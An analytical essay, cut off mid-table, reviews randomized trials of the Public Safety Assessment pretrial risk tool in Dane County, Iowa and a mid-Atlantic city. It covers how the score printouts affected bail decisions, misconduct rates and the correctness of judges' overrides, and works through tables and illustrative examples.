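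The trial can't separate the effects of the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history, because a commissioner received either all three or none. In Kentucky, Albright could isolate the recommendation because judges already knew the risk level. If Hanson described his habits accurately, the recommendation probably mattered less in Dane County than the rest of the sheet. Some of the effect may have come from a clear list of the defendant's cases, since Hanson said prosecutors didn't always know about a pending one.

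In some cases, though, the recommendation apparently decided the outcome. In May 2018, another commissioner, Brian Asmus, held a hearing for a man who had three misdemeanor cases pending and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail and the defense wanted a signature bond. According to Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail*, Asmus called it "a close call" and followed the PSA's recommendation of a signature bond. PBS Wisconsin reported that the man came to court two months later with no new crimes on his record but missed his sentencing in October. It is not known whether he would have appeared if he had been required to deposit the $300.

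### Agreement with and without the printout

The most detailed public figures come from the trial's first year. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares recommendations with decisions in 1,891 cases, counting only each person's first arrest. Staff computed the PSA in every case, so the researchers know what the recommendation would have been even when the commissioner didn't see it.

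| Recommendation | Decision | Printout hidden | Printout shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail (harsh departure) | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond (lenient departure) | 195 | 162 |
| All cases | | 943 | 948 |
| Share in agreement | | 69.9% | 75.5% |

Without the printout, commissioners still made the recommended decision in seven out of ten cases. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance, because most people got a signature bond and most recommendations were for one. If the commissioners had given the same number of signature bonds to people chosen at random, they would still have matched the recommendation in 57% of these cases.

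The printout raised agreement with the recommendation by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points either way. Without it, commissioners would have departed from the recommendation in about 30 cases out of 100, so the printout reduced departures by roughly a fifth. The net change in the Utah trial was also about six points.

The commissioners were much more willing to reject advice to be strict than advice to be lenient.

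| Recommendation | Departures, printout hidden | Departures, printout shown |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |

Commissioners who saw the printout still gave signature bonds to nearly half of the people for whom it recommended cash bail. The fall from 57% to 48% is just large enough to distinguish from chance, but the fall from 15% to 11% is not.

Wisconsin law may help explain the leniency. A commissioner may consider many factors when deciding whether to require cash, but may set the amount no higher than needed to ensure the person returns to court. The county's rules, however, could recommend cash bail because of a high NCA score alone, as they did for the 22-year-old version of the shoplifter. In such cases Hanson, who focused on whether people would come to their next hearing, had a good reason to disagree.

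In Dane County, the PSA printout mainly changed which defendants received cash bail and had almost no effect on how many did. In each group, 705 people, or about 75%, got a signature bond. For every 100 people, the printout moved roughly three from a signature bond to cash bail and two in the opposite direction. Kentucky's recommendation, by contrast, made judges more lenient at every qualifying score.

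The changes offset each other, so they are easier to see when the cases are grouped by score. Greiner and colleagues looked at all 2,262 first-year cases, including repeat arrests. Commissioners with the printout gave more signature bonds to people with an NCA score of 2 and fewer to people with scores of 4, 5 or 6. People with the violence flag were about 15 percentage points less likely to get a signature bond when the printout was available. Hanson could still have paid little attention to the flag, because people with the flag usually had long records, which the printout showed clearly.

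The same report found that bail amounts varied much less with the printout than without it, and called this effect strong. The evidence for it is weak because the researchers used a test that assumes the amounts roughly follow a bell curve, but most were zero and the largest was $1 million. Two extra million-dollar bails in the group without printouts would be enough to produce the whole difference, so a few extreme cases could explain it as well as the printout could.

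### Different decisions, same misconduct

Griffin and colleagues summarized the full trial in January 2024. The effect on decisions was again modest and in the direction of the recommendations. They give the results for people with an NCA score of 5 as an example.

| Decision at an NCA score of 5 | Printout hidden | Printout shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
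| Cash bail above $500 | 23% | 25% |

Most of the additional cash bail was for $500 or less. Wisconsin has no commercial bail bondsmen, so defendants have to come up with the full amount, but some presumably could. This may be one reason the printout didn't measurably change how long people spent in jail.

The printout didn't measurably change anything else the researchers had hoped to improve. Police rearrested 28% of people in the group with printouts and 27% in the group without, a difference small enough to be chance. Missed court dates, violent arrests and several measures of racial fairness also showed no significant difference. Hanson had told one of the researchers in December 2019 that he would be "astonished" if the printout turned out to have no effect on misconduct or time in jail.

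The trial was too small to establish that the PSA "simply had no effect" on these outcomes, as the summary concludes. If cases kept arriving at the first year's rate, the full trial had about 5,600, which gives the difference in rearrest rates a margin of error of more than 2 percentage points. The trial could easily have missed a one-point increase or decrease, which would be worth knowing about.

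Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations for the results. The first is that the PSA didn't predict very well in Dane County. Among people who spent at least one day out of jail, those with high FTA scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. But this comparison may make the PSA look worse than it is. People with high scores were more likely to face cash bail, so more of them may have had a deposit to lose or spent part of the case in jail. The high-scoring people whom commissioners released may also have had something in their favor that the score didn't capture.

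The other explanation is that bail hardly affects behavior. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of people would offend or miss court if given a signature bond but not if given, for example, low cash bail. The other 95% would behave the same way whatever the commissioner decided, so better predictions can't prevent much misconduct by improving bail decisions. The predictions could still help a county identify people it can release without requiring money, and if the 5% figure is right, there must be many such people.

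A simpler reason to expect no visible effect is that the printout changed so few decisions. Suppose it changed six decisions in every 100, and bail affects the behavior of 5% of those people. Even if all six changes were from a signature bond to cash bail, they would prevent misconduct by only 0.3 people in every 100. The changes went in both directions, so the net effect would probably be smaller. Detecting an effect of that size would take dozens of times as many cases. The PSA could have had a larger effect only if the printout had changed decisions mainly for the few people whose behavior depended on them.

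The comparison covers supervision as well as bail. When the commissioner referred someone to pretrial services, staff generally used the supervision level recommended on the printout if there was one, and chose a level themselves if there wasn't. The lack of any difference in misconduct is therefore mild evidence that the PSA's supervision levels worked no better than the staff's own choices, although a small benefit from supervision could have offset a small harm from the bail decisions.

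### Which defendants the printout affected

An average effect near zero could hide larger effects on particular groups. Imai and colleagues looked for these in the same 1,891 first arrests. Their 2023 analysis found suggestive evidence that the printout made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk, and stricter for men whom the researchers classed as risky. The printout appeared to widen the existing gap between men and women and to have little effect on racial differences.

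The rates below follow from their counts.

| Defendants | Cases | Signature bond, printout hidden | Signature bond, printout shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-white women | 154 | 79% | 92% |
| White women | 246 | 79% | 79% |
| Non-white men | 734 | 71% | 70% |
| White men | 757 | 76% | 73% |

All of the increase among women came from non-white women. Only 73 non-white women were in the group with printouts, so the rise from 79% to 92% amounts to about nine people. Imai and colleagues considered the numbers too small to analyze white and non-white women separately. They also examined three outcomes and several age groups, and so many comparisons will produce a few striking differences by chance. The PSA doesn't use sex, so if the effect on women is real, the most likely reason is that their criminal histories were less serious than the commissioner would otherwise have assumed. The county's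 later summary doesn't mention the pattern, and it would be unwise to rely on it unless the full data confirm it.

To study the effect at different levels of risk, Imai and colleagues divide people into three types:

- **Safe:** would not offend or miss court under either decision.
- **Preventable:** would do so if released, but not under the stricter decision.
- **Risky:** would do so under either decision.

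A useful risk assessment should lead to stricter decisions in preventable cases and more lenient ones in safe cases. Stricter decisions in risky cases by definition prevent nothing. To the extent that the men who faced stricter decisions were risky cases, the printout burdened them without protecting anyone.

Nobody can observe which type a person is, because that would require seeing the same person's behavior under both decisions. The researchers estimated each person's type from recorded traits such as age, sex and criminal history. This works only if the commissioner had no other information relevant to misconduct. He often got such information from the defense lawyers, so the researchers also tested how far their results depended on this assumption.

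One result needs less guesswork. A decision can change the outcome only in preventable cases, so any effect of the printout on misconduct must come from them. If the stricter decision never causes misconduct, it follows that

change in strict decisions for preventable cases = (misconduct rate with printout hidden − misconduct rate with printout shown) / share of cases that are preventable.

In the first-year data, 28.0% of people in the hidden group were rearrested, compared with 27.3% in the shown group. If strictness would have prevented a rearrest in 5% of cases, that 0.7-point difference implies that the printout made the commissioner about 14 points more likely to be strict in those cases. Missed court dates rose by about half a point, which by the same formula implies that he became about 10 points less likely to be strict in cases where that would have prevented a missed date. Both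 estimates have a margin of error of roughly 80 points, so the first-year data can't show whether the printout helped the commissioner recognize the people for whom bail mattered.

### Whether seeing some scores changed the other decisions

All of these comparisons assume that printouts in even-numbered cases didn't influence decisions in odd-numbered ones. But Hanson told the researchers that he got better at guessing the hidden scores as he became familiar with the PSA. He knew his guesses could be wrong, because staff searched more databases than he could.

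If he acted on those guesses, the trial understates the PSA's effect. Suppose he would have agreed with 66% of recommendations without ever seeing the PSA, and practice at guessing raised this to 70% in the hidden cases. The full effect would then be about 10 points, but the trial would show only 6. The trial would also understate the effect if he learned from the PSA to give more weight to pending charges in every case.

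Repeat arrests could also let the score influence cases in which it was hidden. Because the trial assigned cases rather than people, the same man could appear with a printout in March and without one in June, and the commissioner might remember him. Imai et al. and Ben-Michael et al. reduced this problem by using only first arrests, but a commissioner could still apply what he learned from one defendant to the next.

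Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, consider a different kind of influence, in which a judge's willingness to follow the PSA depends on what the judge has seen of it so far. A judge who sees scores in only half of cases might disregard them to keep all of her decisions consistent, but follow them more readily if she saw them every day. They write this as

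chance of following a recommendation she disagrees with = *b* + *a* × (share of past cases with a score),

where *b* is her basic willingness and *a* is how much exposure increases it. In a trial like Dane County's the share is one half, so the chance is *b* + *a*/2. If the county then uses scores in every case, it becomes *b* + *a*. The trial therefore underestimates the effect of full adoption by *a*/2 for each recommendation she disagrees with.

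The Dane County commissioners followed about a fifth of the recommendations they would otherwise have rejected. If that share came entirely from exposure to the printout, so that *b* is zero, showing the printout in every case would double the share to about two-fifths, and agreement would rise by 11 points instead of 6.

But exposure could also have the opposite effect. Raji and Liu describe a judge who can respond to only so many high-risk warnings and starts to discount them when they become common. Such a judge would follow the PSA less often once every case had a score, so the trial would overestimate the effect of full adoption. Raji and Liu also model a judge who loses trust after seeing the PSA make mistakes. That seems less relevant to first appearances, where a commissioner makes hundreds of further decisions before learning how a case turned out, and never learns what a detained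 person would have done if released.

To see how much this could matter, they ran simulations with the Dane County data, replacing the single commissioner with two or three imaginary judges. In one version, both judges saw scores in half of their cases. In another, one judge always saw them and the other never did. Switching between these designs changed the estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, a very small group, but hardly at all for white men.

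These simulations show that a trial's design could matter a great deal, but they don't show that it did in Dane County. Raji and Liu assumed that judges respond to exposure and calculated the consequences. They also treated the commissioner's recorded decisions as what a judge would do without a score, although he had a printout in half of those cases. Their results are a reason to be careful with the 5.6-point estimate, but they can't be used to correct it.

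Imai and colleagues tested for influence between cases and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu object that the test could detect only effects that depend on the order of cases, such as a printout at one hearing affecting the next decision. The test shuffles that order, but the commissioner still saw printouts in half of all cases, so it would miss a general change in his habits. This objection seems right, and the test would also miss the effect of Hanson's guessing once he had become good at it.

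They instead favor randomizing judges as well as cases, so that some judges always see scores and others never do. Dane County couldn't have done this because one commissioner heard nearly every case. Even a county with ten judges would have trouble, because judges differ so much that two or three unusually lenient ones could determine the result.

The researchers also assume that the printout affected defendants' behavior only through the commissioner's decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the trial as single-blinded, meaning that defendants didn't know whether the commissioner had a recommendation. But many probably did know. The county told defendants in custody about the study (Clark-Bernhardt 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*), and Hanson usually mentioned the printout aloud in front of the defendant. This is unlikely to have affected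 the results much, since it is hard to see why hearing about a score would make someone miss court.

On January 3, 2020, the county began printing the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody. A change in how closely Hanson followed it after that date would have been useful evidence about the effect of exposure to the score, but the pandemic disrupted the courts within weeks. The trial's results don't seem to have led the county to drop the PSA. In its *2024 Year in Review*, the Dane County Community Justice Council described it as a tool that commissioners may use but need not follow.

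### The unfinished trials in Iowa

More trials could show whether Dane County's results reflect the PSA or just one commissioner. The Access to Justice Lab started two in Iowa in 2018. *A Discussion of Ongoing Efforts to Evaluate the Public Safety Assessment* (Griffin, Greiner and colleagues, 2018) describes both. Polk County began in January and assigned cases by whether the booking number was even or odd. Linn County began in July and used each person's identification number, so a person stayed in the same group after every arrest. Linn County's design prevents a judge from seeing a person's score at one hearing and remembering it at a later one where it is withheld, but she could still learn to guess the scores she isn't shown.

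Both trials were supposed to assign cases for two years and follow them for another two. In 2018 Iowa's legislature passed a budget bill that would have immediately ended the state's four-county pilot of the PSA. Governor Kim Reynolds vetoed those sections, saying the state should "consider and study ways to create a fairer pretrial system", according to Bleeding Heartland's *Reynolds veto spares Polk County justice reform program* (2018). The pilot continued, but Iowa Public Radio (2018) reported that a shorter timeline would limit the research.

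The lab produced an early report that December at the request of the foundation that had funded the PSA, and warned readers not to rely on it. About six in ten cases had finished in Polk County and about four in ten in Linn County. Cases that end quickly tend to involve minor charges and short records, so even a clear result would have applied only to such cases. The researchers found no credible evidence that the PSA had raised or lowered misconduct or time in jail, and asked the state to let the trials finish.

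The next year's justice system budget barred Iowa courts from using the PSA in pretrial hearings from July 1, 2019, according to Bleeding Heartland's *Reynolds, GOP killed way to reduce racial, economic disparities in Iowa courts*. This time the governor let the ban stand. Polk County therefore had at most 18 months of random assignment and Linn County at most 12. That could still be a lot of evidence, because Polk County alone had held more than 9,000 first appearances by the end of 2018, well over the number in the whole Dane County trial. No fuller results from Iowa seem to have appeared. In January 2024 the lab told Dane County that it was checking whether weak prediction and ineffective bail also explained what happened at its other sites, and promised to report the combined results.

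## Whether departures in Dane County were correct

In the trial's first-year data, Dane County's commissioners appear to have made about as many mistakes with the PSA printout as without it. If they had followed every PSA recommendation, they would have required cash from more people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. But the recommendations were stricter than the commissioners' decisions, so this doesn't show that the commissioners were better at telling who was risky.

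These results come from a 2025 paper in the journal *PNAS*, in which Ben-Michael and colleagues presented a method for comparing mistakes and applied it to the trial's 1,891 first arrests.

### What counts as a mistake

The method grades every decision by what the person would have done on a signature bond.

| On a signature bond, the person would | Decision: signature bond | Decision: cash bail |
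|---|---|---|
| Stay out of trouble | Correct | False positive |
| Get into trouble | False negative | Correct |

The researchers chose this standard partly because the PSA is meant to predict how people behave when released without a deposit.

The researchers assess each decision separately for each outcome, so the same decision can be right for one outcome and wrong for another. The signature bond in the "close call" of May 2018, for example, looks correct for new arrests but was a false negative for missed court dates, because the man missed his sentencing. The *PNAS* article reports results only for new arrests, while the 2024 version also covers missed court dates and violent arrests.

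The standard doesn't account for the effects of cash bail. A false positive counts the same whether the person deposits $200 and goes home that afternoon or spends three months in jail. Cash bail also counts as correct when someone pays it and then commits an offense he would have committed anyway. If Griffin and colleagues are right that bail changes the behavior of only about 5% of people, many of the "correct" cash bails prevented nothing. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the right decision may depend on how a person would behave both with and without cash bail, but grading decisions that way would require stronger assumptions.

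Arrests are also an imperfect record of crime. Police miss many offenses and sometimes arrest innocent people, so some of the grades are wrong even where the outcome is known.

### Measuring a change in mistakes without knowing the total

Because of the selective labels problem, researchers can count false negatives but not false positives, so the total number of mistakes is unknown in both halves of the trial. Random assignment still lets them estimate the difference between the totals.

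Here are invented results for a trial with 1,000 people in each group.

| | Printout hidden | Printout shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new arrest (correct) | 560 | 580 |
| Signature bond, new arrest (false negative) | 190 | 170 |
| Cash bail (correct or false positive) | 250 | 250 |

The printout reduced false negatives by 20. People were assigned to the two groups at random, so apart from random variation, both groups must contain the same number of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. We don't know that number, but we can try several values and calculate the change in false positives for each.

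| People in each group who would stay out of trouble | False positives, printout hidden | False positives, printout shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| 700 | 140 | 120 | −20 |
| 800 | 240 | 220 | −20 |

If the number is 700, for example, and 560 of them got signature bonds in the first group, the other 140 must have gotten cash bail. In the second group 580 got signature bonds, which leaves 120. The change is always −20, because everyone who would stay out of trouble gets either a correct signature bond or an unnecessary cash bail. An increase in one is a decrease in the other:

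change in false positives = −(change in correct signature bonds)

Adding the change in false negatives gives

change in all mistakes = change in false negatives − change in correct signature bonds.

In the example that is −20 − 20, or 40 fewer mistakes per 1,000 people. The total for the group without printouts could be anywhere from 230 to 430 in the three rows above, but the improvement is 40 in each. (The *PNAS* article prints the step for false positives without the minus sign. Its final formula is correct, and so is the derivation in the 2024 version.)

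This calculation can reveal an improvement that a comparison of rearrest rates would miss. Suppose bail never affects anyone's behavior. After seeing the printout, a commissioner gives cash bail instead of a signature bond to one person who will be rearrested, and a signature bond instead of cash bail to one person who won't. The number of rearrests stays the same, but the commissioner makes two fewer mistakes. So the flat rearrest rate in the full trial doesn't settle whether the printout helped commissioners choose the right people.

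### No measurable improvement with the printout

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in false negatives, false positives or total mistakes when commissioners had the printout. The same was true when they looked separately at men, women, white people and non-white people.

Because 705 people in each group got a signature bond, the false negatives and false positives had to rise or fall almost together. If one more of those bonds goes to someone who is later arrested, one fewer goes to someone who stays out of trouble, and that person gets cash bail instead. The test therefore depends on whether the people who got signature bonds with the printout were arrested less often than those who got them without it.

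The estimates aren't precise enough to rule out that the printout improved decisions, although the researchers call them "relatively precise". By a rough calculation, the change in the share of wrong decisions has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way. If the printout moved decisions only toward the advice, it changed about six in every 100. Even if all six went from wrong to right, the improvement might not have been distinguishable from chance.

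The data are also incomplete. According to the *PNAS* article, which presents its results as an illustration of the method, they cover around 40% of the cases in the trial. In the description of a software package that includes the data, Imai and colleagues say that the records cover only half of the planned follow-up period. Someone arrested late in a long case could therefore appear to have had no new arrest. They say they use the data "only to illustrate methods, not to draw substantive conclusions". The article's abstract nevertheless states without qualification that the recommendations do not improve the accuracy of bail decisions. Griffin and colleagues' summary of the full trial gives no error counts that could confirm or correct that claim.

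The analysis leaves out repeat arrests because a person enters the trial a second time only after another arrest, which may depend on the first bail decision and therefore on whether the commissioner had a printout. *Longitudinal Causal Inference with Selective Eligibility* (2024) calls this problem selective eligibility and develops a way to study later arrests in the same trial. Using only first arrests avoids the problem, but it also removes many later cases of people with growing records, for whom a clear list of past and pending cases might be most useful.

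### Which recommendations the commissioners rejected

A commissioner who seldom follows recommendations can still use them well if he accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones. To test for this, Ben-Michael and colleagues split the cases by recommendation and compared the departures in the two groups.

The printout reduced lenient departures by about eight per 100 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail. If the commissioners were good at recognizing sound advice, most of those eight departures should have involved people who would have been arrested after release on a signature bond. The remaining departures would then have been correct more often than those in the group without printouts.

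The researchers found no significant sign of this. They found none for harsh departures either, where they used the same reasoning to work out how many additional signature bonds were correct. They conclude that the judge "does not necessarily override the PSA recommendations correctly".

The test measures whether the commissioner's departures changed when he saw the advice, not how often they were correct. If 70% of his lenient departures were correct both with and without the printout, most of them would be right, but the test would show no improvement. It is also a weaker test than the one for all cases, because each group contained only about 340 people for whom the PSA recommended cash bail.

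### Replacing the commissioner with the recommendation

We can judge whether the departures were right on balance by asking whether the county would have made fewer mistakes by following every PSA recommendation. The commissioner and the PSA are both right or both wrong when they agree, and exactly one of them is right when they disagree. So following the PSA every time would have led to fewer mistakes only if most of the commissioner's departures were wrong.

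No defendant in the trial got a decision from the PSA alone, but the records can partly show whether departures were correct. The table shows the departures in the group without printouts. The numbers of people are real, but the split of the 195 is invented.

| Departure | People | Commissioner right | PSA right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 195 | 135 | 60 |
| Harsh | 89 | unknown | unknown |

Outcomes are visible only for the lenient departures. If none of the 89 people in the second row would have been arrested, the PSA was right about all of them and would have made 14 fewer mistakes than the commissioner (149 wrong departures against 135 right ones). If all 89 would have been arrested, it would have made 164 more mistakes. Without further assumptions, one can only state such a range, or bound.

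The other half of the trial narrows the range. People for whom the PSA recommended a signature bond should be equally likely to get into trouble in both groups. Commissioners with the printout went against that recommendation for 70 people, compared with 89 for commissioners without it, so the outcomes of more of these people are visible. In the real data, this narrows the range for total mistakes from about 19 percentage points to 15 or less.

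In Utah, researchers may be able to produce an estimate more precise than a range. Imai and colleagues obtained the police statements and other materials that judges there saw when deciding, since everything was in an online file. If one defendant was released and another with a very similar file was not, researchers could plausibly use the first person's behavior to estimate what the second would have done if released. That is riskier in Dane County, where lawyers could tell the commissioner something that isn't in the data.

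Despite the range, the PSA alone would clearly have produced substantially more false positives than the commissioners did. With the invented numbers, the PSA would have required cash from the 135 people who got a signature bond against its advice and stayed out of trouble. Even if it had avoided a false positive in all 89 cases with missing outcomes, it would still have had 46 more than the commissioners.

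The difference in false positives was particularly large for non-white people. They were also the only group for whom the PSA alone clearly made more mistakes in total, judged by new arrests. Biased policing probably doesn't explain this. If police arrest non-white people more readily, some of those arrested while out on a signature bond had done nothing serious, and the cash bail that the PSA recommended for them would have been even less justified than it appears from the figures.

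The PSA and the commissioners generally did not differ significantly in false negatives. According to the abstract, replacing the judge with an algorithm "yields worse classification performance", but when the algorithm is the PSA and the outcome is new arrests, the evidence for this is firm only for false positives, not for the overall number of mistakes.

The researchers ran the same comparison with Llama 3, a language model that newer ones have since surpassed. When given only the PSA's inputs, it also produced more false positives than the commissioners.

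### How much a false positive has to matter

Whether the commissioner or the PSA is preferable depends on how bad an unnecessary cash bail is compared with an arrest after a signature bond. Let *c* be the cost of a false positive when a false negative costs 1. The total cost of a set of decisions is then

false negatives + *c* × false positives.

In the invented example, the PSA compares best with the commissioner if all 89 harsh departures were false positives. Following the PSA would then avoid 60 false negatives and add 46 false positives, so total harm would change by 46*c* − 60. This is above zero if *c* is more than about 1.3, so anyone who thinks an unnecessary cash bail is at least that many times as bad as a false negative should prefer the commissioner's decisions, whatever the 89 people would have done.

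Using the real data and allowing for chance, Ben-Michael and colleagues put this threshold at 1.78 for new arrests. Below that value, the evidence doesn't favor either side. The PSA alone was never clearly preferable at any value of *c* they tried, from 0.01 to 100. For white people and for women, the comparison was inconclusive at every value.

They summarize this by saying human decisions are preferable when a false positive is about as bad as a false negative, or worse. But 1.78 is well above 1, so a person who considers the two mistakes equally bad can't use this evidence to choose between the commissioner and the PSA.

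Many people would set *c* above 1.78 if a false positive meant weeks in jail for someone who had not been convicted. It is less obvious that *c* should be that high when a false positive means a $300 deposit that the court later returns. Since the analysis gives every cash bail the same weight, the reader has to choose a single value of *c* for both situations.

The 2024 version gives thresholds of 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent arrests. The second seems to strongly favor the commissioners, mostly because violent arrests are rare. Only 5% of people had one, so nearly everyone who got cash bail only on the PSA's advice would count as a false positive. Some of them would have missed court or been arrested for something else, which the recommendation was also supposed to prevent. The threshold for missed court dates is arguably the most relevant, because Wisconsin law ties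 the amount of bail to getting people back to court.

### A stricter rule or a worse prediction

The PSA recommended cash bail for 679 of the 1,891 people, or 36%. The commissioners ordered it for 481, or 25%. Most people in the trial weren't arrested again, so almost any rule that requires cash bail for another 11% of people will produce more false positives than the commissioners did, however well it ranks people by risk.

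In the group without printouts, the PSA recommended cash bail in 106 more cases than the commissioners ordered it. If seven in ten of those defendants would have stayed out of trouble, the extra strictness alone would add about 74 false positives. In the invented example, the true difference in false positives was between 46 and 135, a range that includes 74. The PSA could therefore have been better or worse than the commissioners at identifying risky people and still produced a similar number of false positives.

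So this is mainly evidence against the county's cut-offs. Local officials could have raised the cut-off for recommending cash bail from 5 to 6 without changing the PSA. A fairer test of the predictions would use a rule that recommends cash bail for 25% of people, the same share as the commissioners. The method allows this because it can assess any recommendations that researchers can compute from the records.

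Based on this comparison, making these recommendations binding would have led to more unnecessary cash bail, with no clear reduction in false negatives.

### When a commissioner should follow the PSA

Ben-Michael and colleagues also searched for the best rule under which the commissioner follows the PSA for some people and decides alone for the rest. The rule had to be based on the three PSA scores, and if it applied at one level of risk, it had to apply at every higher level.

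For new arrests, the best rule was to follow the PSA only when a person had the violence flag and relatively high FTA and NCA scores. About 300 of the 1,891 people had the flag, and only some of them had scores that high. The county's framework automatically recommended cash bail for anyone with the flag, so the rule means requiring cash bail from flagged people with high scores and ignoring the recommendation for everyone else.

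The rule would reduce the share of wrong decisions by only an estimated 0.4 percentage points compared with letting the commissioner decide alone. That is about three fewer mistakes in the group of 943 people without printouts.

The search was also tilted against advice to be lenient. It favored following the PSA only where this would reduce mistakes even under the worst assumption about missing outcomes. When the PSA recommends cash bail, no relevant outcomes are missing, because anyone treated differently got a signature bond. When the PSA recommends a signature bond, the worst assumption is roughly that everyone who got cash bail instead would have been arrested. That assumption makes the commissioner's harsh departures look correct, so the search could hardly ever favor following advice to release. This is a cautious choice for someone who trusts commissioners by default, but it doesn't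 show that the PSA's advice to release was poor.

In a second search, the researchers looked for the best rule for when the county should show the printout. For new arrests, the best rule was again to show it only for people with the flag and high scores, which reduced the share of wrong decisions by 1 percentage point compared with never showing it. The researchers conclude that the county should withhold the PSA in the vast majority of cases. But the 2024 version of their paper also reports the best rule of the opposite kind, which is to show the printout only for people with low enough scores.

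| Outcome | Fewer wrong decisions if shown only at high scores | Fewer wrong decisions if shown only at low scores |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 1.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Missed court date | 0.1 points | 3.2 points |
| Violent arrest | 0.1 points | 2.3 points |

For new arrests, the two opposite policies work about equally well. For the other two outcomes, showing the printout only for low scores looks much better. Picking the best of many rules will usually produce some apparent benefit even if the printout is useless, because the chosen rule will fit chance patterns in the data. These figures are too small and inconsistent for a county to use in deciding which defendants' scores its commissioners should see.

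## Whether overrides in a mid-Atlantic city beat the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates that about 90% of bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city were worse than the city's risk score at choosing whom to release, and about 10% were better. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 has the same percentages. The detailed results below are from the 2023 version.

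The mid-Atlantic study tested only whether the judge or the algorithm was better at identifying risky defendants, setting aside how strict the algorithm was. Its finding therefore does not necessarily contradict Dane County's, though it appears to. In Dane County, following every PSA recommendation would have led to more unnecessary cash bail.

### Overrides in the city's bail court

The city was one of the first in the country to use a pretrial algorithm. It developed the tool itself, tested it on local defendants, and began giving judges scores and recommendations in the mid-2000s. The study covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020.

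Each defendant gets an FTA score and an NCA score, both from 1 to 6. The algorithm recommends detention for anyone with an NCA score of 6, whatever their FTA score. It recommends release for everyone else, often with regular check-ins by phone or in person.

Judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing began. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail, generally for less than five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there, and the public defender added little.

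One sample report describes a homeless defendant charged with endangering the welfare of children. The defendant scored 4 for new criminal activity and 5 for failure to appear, so the algorithm recommended release with in-person check-ins. But a pretrial officer recommended something stricter. The officer cited a threat to others and signs of mental illness, and noted that the defendant was already on release for similar charges. The judge could follow the algorithm, the officer or neither.

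| Algorithm's recommendation | Released | Detained | Overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release (31,992) | 28,208 | 3,784 | 12% |
| Detention (5,863) | 3,142 | 2,721 | 54% |

Judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations overall. In nearly a third of the harsh overrides, the judge was following a pretrial officer's advice to depart from the algorithm.

Judges still relied on the algorithm. The release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the risk-point cutoff where the recommendation switched from release to detention, although people just above and below the cutoff had very similar records. The NCA score in the report also changed from 5 to 6 at the cutoff, so the drop combines the effects of the score and the recommendation.

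The table counts who got out of jail, so a case with money bail counts as a release if the defendant paid and a detention if he couldn't. Judges had set money bail for 82% of the people released against advice to detain. They had also set it for 32% of those released in line with the advice, even though the algorithm never recommends money bail. If any money bail counted as a departure from advice to release, as it did in Kentucky, the harsh override rate would be about 40% instead of 12%.

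### Separating strictness from skill

A judge may override an algorithm because she tolerates less risk or because she disagrees about who is risky. Suppose 100 defendants have the following scores.

| Risk score | People | Would miss court or be rearrested if released |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 70 | 7 |
| Medium | 20 | 5 |
| High | 10 | 4 |

The algorithm recommends releasing the 90 people with low or medium scores. If the court followed this advice, 12 of the 90, or 13%, would get into trouble. Three judges each release only 70 people.

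| | Low scores released | Medium scores released | High scores released | Got into trouble | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 70 | 0 | 0 | 7 (10%) | 20 |
| Judge B | 55 | 10 | 5 | 12 (17%) | 30 |
| Judge C | 60 | 8 | 2 | 4 (6%) | 24 |

Judge A's 10% looks better than the algorithm's 13%, but she ranks people exactly as the algorithm does and is just stricter. Angelova and colleagues remove this advantage by asking how the algorithm would have done with the same number of releases:

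effect of the judge's discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the judge's release rate.

Releasing the 70 people with the lowest scores would give a misconduct rate of 10%. Judge A matches that, so her 20 overrides did not change her accuracy. Judge C is 4 points better than the algorithm. Judge B is 7 points worse, and slightly worse than a judge who picks 70 people at random, since 16% of all 100 defendants would commit misconduct.

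Compared with Judge A, Judge B released five more people who got into trouble and detained five more who would have behaved well, so he did worse however one weighs the two kinds of mistakes.

The method measures the combined effect of all the ways a judge's choices differ from the algorithm's ranking, after moving the algorithm's cut-off to match the judge. It doesn't assess each override separately. It also gives the algorithm a small advantage, because it ranks people by their exact NCA points, from 0 to 30, while the report showed judges only the score from 1 to 6. Judges could work out the points themselves, but they had only minutes for each case.

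### Estimating what detained people would have done

To grade Judge B, we need to know how the 15 low-scoring people he detained would have behaved if released. His own records can't show this, but other judges' records can help because the city assigned judges to cases almost at random.

The court ran day and night with judges on rotating shifts, so a defendant's judge depended mostly on the time of the arrest. Among people who came in at similar times, those who got lenient judges had much the same records and backgrounds as those who got strict ones. Each judge's low-scoring defendants should therefore be about as risky as any other judge's.

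If one judge released every low-scoring defendant, her cases would show how often the whole group gets into trouble when released. If no judge did, researchers can estimate that rate by extending the pattern across judges. For example, if one judge releases 80% of low-scoring defendants and 8% of those released get into trouble, while another releases 90% and 9% of those released get into trouble, a straight line through the two points reaches 10% at full release. That is the correct rate for the 70 low-scoring people in the example.

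Angelova and colleagues fitted such a line to the results of all 62 judges for each of nine possible cut-offs. The table shows four of them.

| People released if the cut-off were | Share of all defendants | Estimated misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 NCA points or fewer | 69.4% | 11.5% |
| 18 or fewer (the actual cut-off) | 84.5% | 13.8% |
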